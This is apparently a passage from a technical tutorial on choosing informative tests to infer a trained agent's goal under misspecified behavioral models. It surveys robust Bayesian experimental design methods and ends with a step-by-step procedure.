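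If the investigator moves the coin to the other route, the network keeps taking action 1 and misses the coin, which reveals its habit. An agent with the coin goal would do this 1.8% of the time at β = 1. If the investigator has already seen five trips past the coin, this one result shifts the odds to about 9 to 1 in favor of the rightward goal.

The unknown habit also changes which test scores best. The table gives the expected gain from five runs of test B at high β, starting from even odds.

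| Layout of the five runs | Ties assumed random | Tie habit unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always on the same route | 0.90 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Coin on one route three times, on the other twice | 0.90 bits | 0.94 bits |

Moving the coin has no benefit under the first assumption but is clearly worthwhile under the second. An investigator who chooses runs one at a time would also decide to move the coin. After five trips past the coin, a sixth run with the same layout is expected to yield 0.06 bits, and a run with the coin moved 0.45 bits. Expected information gain can therefore guard against an error if the investigator has listed that error as a possibility.

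### When adaptive tests do worse than random ones

Many procedures update the investigator's beliefs after each result and then pick the test with the highest expected gain. Guarantees for such methods generally assume a correct model. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, show a person pairs of robot trajectories, chosen ten pairs at a time, and infer the person's reward function from the answers. They prove that their method narrows down the possible rewards nearly as well as the best adaptive strategy, given enough extra questions. The proof requires the person's answers to follow the Boltzmann rule exactly.

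*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the model is wrong. *Active learning bias* means that a model fitted to the chosen tests predicts worse across all the situations of interest than the best version of the same model. It arises because the most informative tests are rarely a representative sample of those situations.

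Their first case was fitting a curve. The true relationship was quadratic, and the investigator assumed a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. For each assumption, they simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements each. With a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive measurements reached the best possible accuracy sooner than random ones. With a straight line, adaptive measurements led to worse predictions than random ones, and more measurements did not close the gap.

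For example, the best places to measure a straight line are its two ends. But if the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 100, a line through the two ends has a typical error of about 1,800, while the best line has a typical error of about 750. Measuring only the ends would not reveal this problem, because the line fails in the middle.

The second case is closer to goal inference. In 1,000 simulated experiments, the investigator chose from 200 gambles to offer simulated people, who could accept or refuse. Each gamble offered some chance of winning one amount and otherwise meant losing another. The investigator assumed expected utility theory, with one parameter for how the value of money grows with the amount. The simulated people followed *prospect theory*, in which losses count for more than gains and people misweigh probabilities. Choosing gambles adaptively again gave worse predictions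 than choosing them at random. When the people did follow expected utility theory, adaptive choice gave equally good predictions sooner.

Suppose people are offered a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $10. In the assumed model, the gamble is worth zero whatever the parameter's value, so the model always predicts that people accept half the time. A person who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, and is otherwise undistorted, would accept only 8% of the time, so this gamble would quickly show that the model is wrong. But an adaptive procedure would not favor it, because every parameter value predicts the same result and the expected information gain is therefore zero.

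Sloman and colleagues then tried assuming more noise than there was. In the curve-fitting case, raising the assumed noise from 100 to 1,000 removed the bias. Nearly all the benefit came from the noisier model's wider predictions, which are less wrong, rather than from its selecting different measurements. When they kept the measurements selected under the old noise level and changed only the noise assumed in the fitting, the bias fell by almost the same amount.

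Assuming more noise also reduced the bias in the gambles. In a third case, with yes-or-no results, it reduced the bias but never removed it. All the evidence comes from simulations, and in the gambles the investigator assumed a single fixed noise level. Sloman and colleagues leave open what happens when the investigator is uncertain about the noise level and learns it as testing proceeds.

### Averaging over several noise models

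For tests A and B, an investigator could give equal weight to β = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 and use the averaged action probabilities in the formula for the gain. The gain is then 0.29 bits for test A and 0.23 for test B. If the investigator could learn the true β first, the gain from test A would average 0.40 bits, so uncertainty about β reduces it by about a quarter.

An investigator who cares about the worst case would choose test B. Over the same four values, test B is always worth at least 0.13 bits, while test A is worth as little as 0.04. Averaging favors test A, so the investigator needs to decide between the average and the worst case as well as list the noise models.

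Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, learn what people want from a wearable robot by putting a prior on β, inferring it together with the reward, and averaging over both when rating the next question. They report that the method remained effective across noise levels, but only in tests with simulated users, 30 in the main comparisons.

When β is one of the unknowns, the investigator has to decide whether learning β counts as information. A level in which both goals favor the same step by a gap of 1 doesn't help distinguish the goals, but it scores 0.11 bits if information about β is included. Such a level makes a good calibration task, but a score meant to separate goals should count only information about the goals.

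Averaging requires more trials to reach the same confidence, even when the right model is on the list. It also doesn't protect against errors that are not on the list, such as a tie habit when the list contains only values of β.

### Designing under one model and analyzing under another

The investigator can choose an experiment using one model and analyze the data with another. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, choose the experiment by averaging over results from a "designer model" and plan to analyze the data with a fitted model. The designer model can be more complex than any model the investigator would want to fit. In one of their applications, to nonlinear models that don't quite match reality, the designs looked like a compromise between the standard design and a *space-filling* design, which spreads the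 measurements evenly over the possible settings.

In test B, the designer model could include the tie habit while the analysis keeps the plain Boltzmann rule. The investigator would then put the coin on one route three times and on the other twice. A network with the rightward goal that always takes action 1 passes the coin three times and misses it twice. At β = 1, the plain analysis of this network favors the rightward goal by about 100 to 1, whereas it favored the coin goal by about 30 to 1 when the coin was always in the same place. The balanced layout corrects the error without requiring the analyst to estimate the habit.

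This takes extra computation, since the investigator has to simulate results from one model and analyze them with another. It also protects only against errors that the designer model contains. If a coin-seeking network has a habit of taking action 1 strong enough to override the coin, it will look like a network with the rightward goal in the balanced layout.

### Giving each result less weight

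Another approach leaves the model as it is and reduces the influence of every observation. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a general loss ℓ, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−ω × ℓ)

If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, this amounts to raising the likelihood to the power ω, and ω = 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule. They then define the *Gibbs expected information gain*, which measures how far this posterior moves from the prior, as a KL divergence, averaged over the possible results with weights from the same loss. Results that fit the model badly therefore count for less both in choosing the test and in interpreting it.

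In test A, setting ω = 0.5 has the same effect as halving β, so at β = 1 the expected gain drops from 0.16 bits to 0.04. In the tie-habit example, five trials give odds of 5.7 to 1 for the wrong goal instead of 32 to 1. But ten trials give 32 to 1, because lowering ω only slows the error. Modeling the habit kept the odds at 11 to 1 after ten trials, and moving the coin reversed the odds.

Barlas and colleagues compared their method with standard adaptive design on four simulated problems, testing each with a correct model, with corrupted data and with the wrong noise distribution. In one problem, the investigator learned someone's preferences from ten choices between two baskets of goods, and ω = 0.6 gave low error in all three conditions. In another, the investigator took five measurements of a drug's concentration over time, each with a 50% chance of being an outlier. For this problem,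 Barlas and colleagues used ω = 0.2 and a loss that discounts outliers. Their method often beat the standard one when the model was wrong, but it did worse when the model was right because it learned too slowly.

The choice of loss also mattered. In the drug problem, with the wrong model, the version that simply raised the likelihood to the power 0.2 made worse predictions as data accumulated. Barlas and colleagues acknowledge that few methods exist for choosing ω before any data are collected, which is when a test designer has to choose it.

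### Planning for the worst model within a budget

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of test as a game. The investigator chooses a test, then an imaginary opponent chooses how the data really arise, trying to make the test uninformative. The opponent can depart from the assumed model only by a limited KL divergence, the *misspecification budget*. The best test has the largest information gain when the opponent plays as well as it can.

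When a test is meant to distinguish between two goals, one can calculate the smallest budget the opponent needs to make it worthless. At β = 1, the opponent needs 0.17 bits to ruin test A, by making agents with either goal step right half the time. It needs 0.33 bits to ruin test B, by making both kinds of agent pass the coin 88% of the time, so test B is the safer choice for this agent. At β = 2, test A is safer, because ruining it takes 0.63 bits and ruining test B takes 0.47.

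Instead of computing the game directly, Abdulsamad and colleagues derive a formula for the value of a test. Written for goals R and results x, it is

gain_α = α/(α − 1) × log Σ_x [ Σ_R P(R) × P(x | R)^α ]^(1/α)

α lies between 0 and 1. A larger budget makes α smaller, and as α approaches 1 the formula becomes the ordinary expected information gain. The worst case also determines the belief update, which raises the likelihood to the power α. Barlas and colleagues chose a similar rule for its robustness, while here the rule follows from the game.

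At β = 1.5, the ordinary gain slightly favors test A, with 0.31 bits to 0.30 for test B. At α = 0.5, test B leads by 0.20 to 0.17 and stays ahead until β reaches about 1.66. The formula penalizes tests whose gain varies a lot, and test A's gain does because 18% of its steps are slips, each of which moves the odds the wrong way by a factor of 4.5.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the formula on two problems, using simulated data that did not follow the assumed model. In the first, fitting a straight line, extreme measurements were more common than assumed. In the second, a trial comparing the success rates of two groups, the counts varied more than assumed. The table gives the typical error of the final estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

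| Problem | α | Random tests | Tests chosen by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| Straight line | 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| Two groups | 1 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Two groups | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

In the straight-line example, most of the improvement came from choosing the tests well, and distrusting the model added little. In the trial, the standard choice of test was barely better than a random one, and lowering α improved both the choice of test and the estimate.

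The comparison with the Gibbs gain on a 100-person trial shows a risk of strong caution. At α = 0.147, the Gibbs gain put 39 people in the first group. The maximin formula put nobody there, so the trial gave data on only one of the two groups it was meant to compare. The maximin formula's average error was still slightly lower (0.071 versus 0.076) because the prior alone gave a tolerable estimate for the empty group. When choosing between goals, an investigator should look at the selected tests as well as their scores.

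Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that the value of every test falls to zero as α approaches 0. They describe α as a subjective choice, like a prior, that the investigator makes before seeing data. In the trial, the error was lowest at intermediate values of α, but an investigator with an unknown agent doesn't have these error measurements to guide the choice. Tasks where the agent's goal is known could help, since the divergence between predicted and observed behavior on those tasks gives a rough idea of the budget needed for that agent.

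### Keeping some tests random

Random tests protect against errors nobody has listed, because they are chosen without using the behavioral model. Sloman and colleagues recommend adding such exploratory trials to an adaptive procedure. In the gambling case, random selection would sometimes offer the even bet that the adaptive procedure does not offer.

Choosing some tests at random loses more information when more of the possible tests are useless for separating the goals. Suppose there are ten possible levels, and only two of them, tests A and B, separate the goals. At β = 2, a random level gives 0.08 bits on average, compared with 0.47 for test A. Giving a fifth of the runs to random levels therefore reduces the expected information from a first run by about a sixth.

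Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that how much it helps to choose questions adaptively depends on where the noise comes from. They simulated people choosing between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each person scored the cases by adding up weighted features, and the investigator tried to learn the weights from 5 to 50 choices. With 50 simulated people per setting, the researchers compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One chose the question with the highest expected information gain, and the other chose the question whose answer was most uncertain under the current estimate.

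In the *response noise* condition, people scored both cases correctly and then made a random error in comparing them, so they erred more often when the scores were close. This resembles the Boltzmann rule. The information-based method beat random questions even with a lot of noise, and in one very noisy setting it did so after as few as 20 questions. The other adaptive method lost its advantage as the noise grew.

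In the *preference noise* condition, the person's weights varied randomly from one question to the next, as in Apesteguia and Ballester's random parameter model. In this condition, both adaptive methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. When the weights instead changed permanently partway through, adaptive questions could do worse than random ones, because the adaptive methods chose later questions based on answers that no longer applied. This happened particularly with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions.

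Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who used rules or features that the investigator's model left out. The advantage of adaptive questions shrank as the mismatch grew. The preference-noise result suggests caution with a network that may pursue different goals on different runs, such as one that learned by imitating demonstrators with mixed goals. Repeating a test at the start and end of a session is an easy way to look for drift.

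### An order of work

An investigator can combine these methods as follows.

1. Write down the goal hypotheses and compute the value gaps for every candidate test, using the same reward units throughout. A careless choice of units changes the expected gains just as it changes the odds.

2. List the behavioral models that the known-goal checks have not ruled out. The list should include a range of β, a possible tie habit and any habit that training could have taught, such as always stepping right. Allow each error under every goal, and fix the prior weights now, before any test.

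3. Compute the expected information gain about the goal under each model separately, then under the weighted average. If the best test depends on β, as it does for tests A and B, measure β more precisely around the point where the ranking changes, or include both tests.

4. Ask which listed error would make an agent with one goal behave like an agent with the other, and add a test that separates them. Moving the coin does this for a tie habit. For an agent that may always step right, use a level in which both goals require a step left. That level is worth nothing for the goal on its own, but one step left rules out the habit, and ten steps right in test A at β = 1 then count at their full 22,000 to 1. Choosing tests only by their individual gains would miss it, so rate whole sets of tests.

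5. Simulate agents with each goal and each listed error, run the planned analysis on them, and count how often it ends up confident in the wrong goal. If that happens often, change the tests first. Raise the assumed noise, or lower ω or α, only for the errors that no available test can expose.

6. Reserve some runs for levels chosen at random from the situations of interest, perhaps a fifth of the total, and write down each hypothesis's predictions for them.

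7. Run the tests in small batches. After each batch, check the random runs against the predictions. If no goal under any listed model predicts them well, stop and revise the list, because further adaptive tests would rely on a model that has already failed. Run new tests after any revision.

8. Report the odds under each behavioral model as well as the average. If they favor different goals, use the next batch for whichever test best separates those models.
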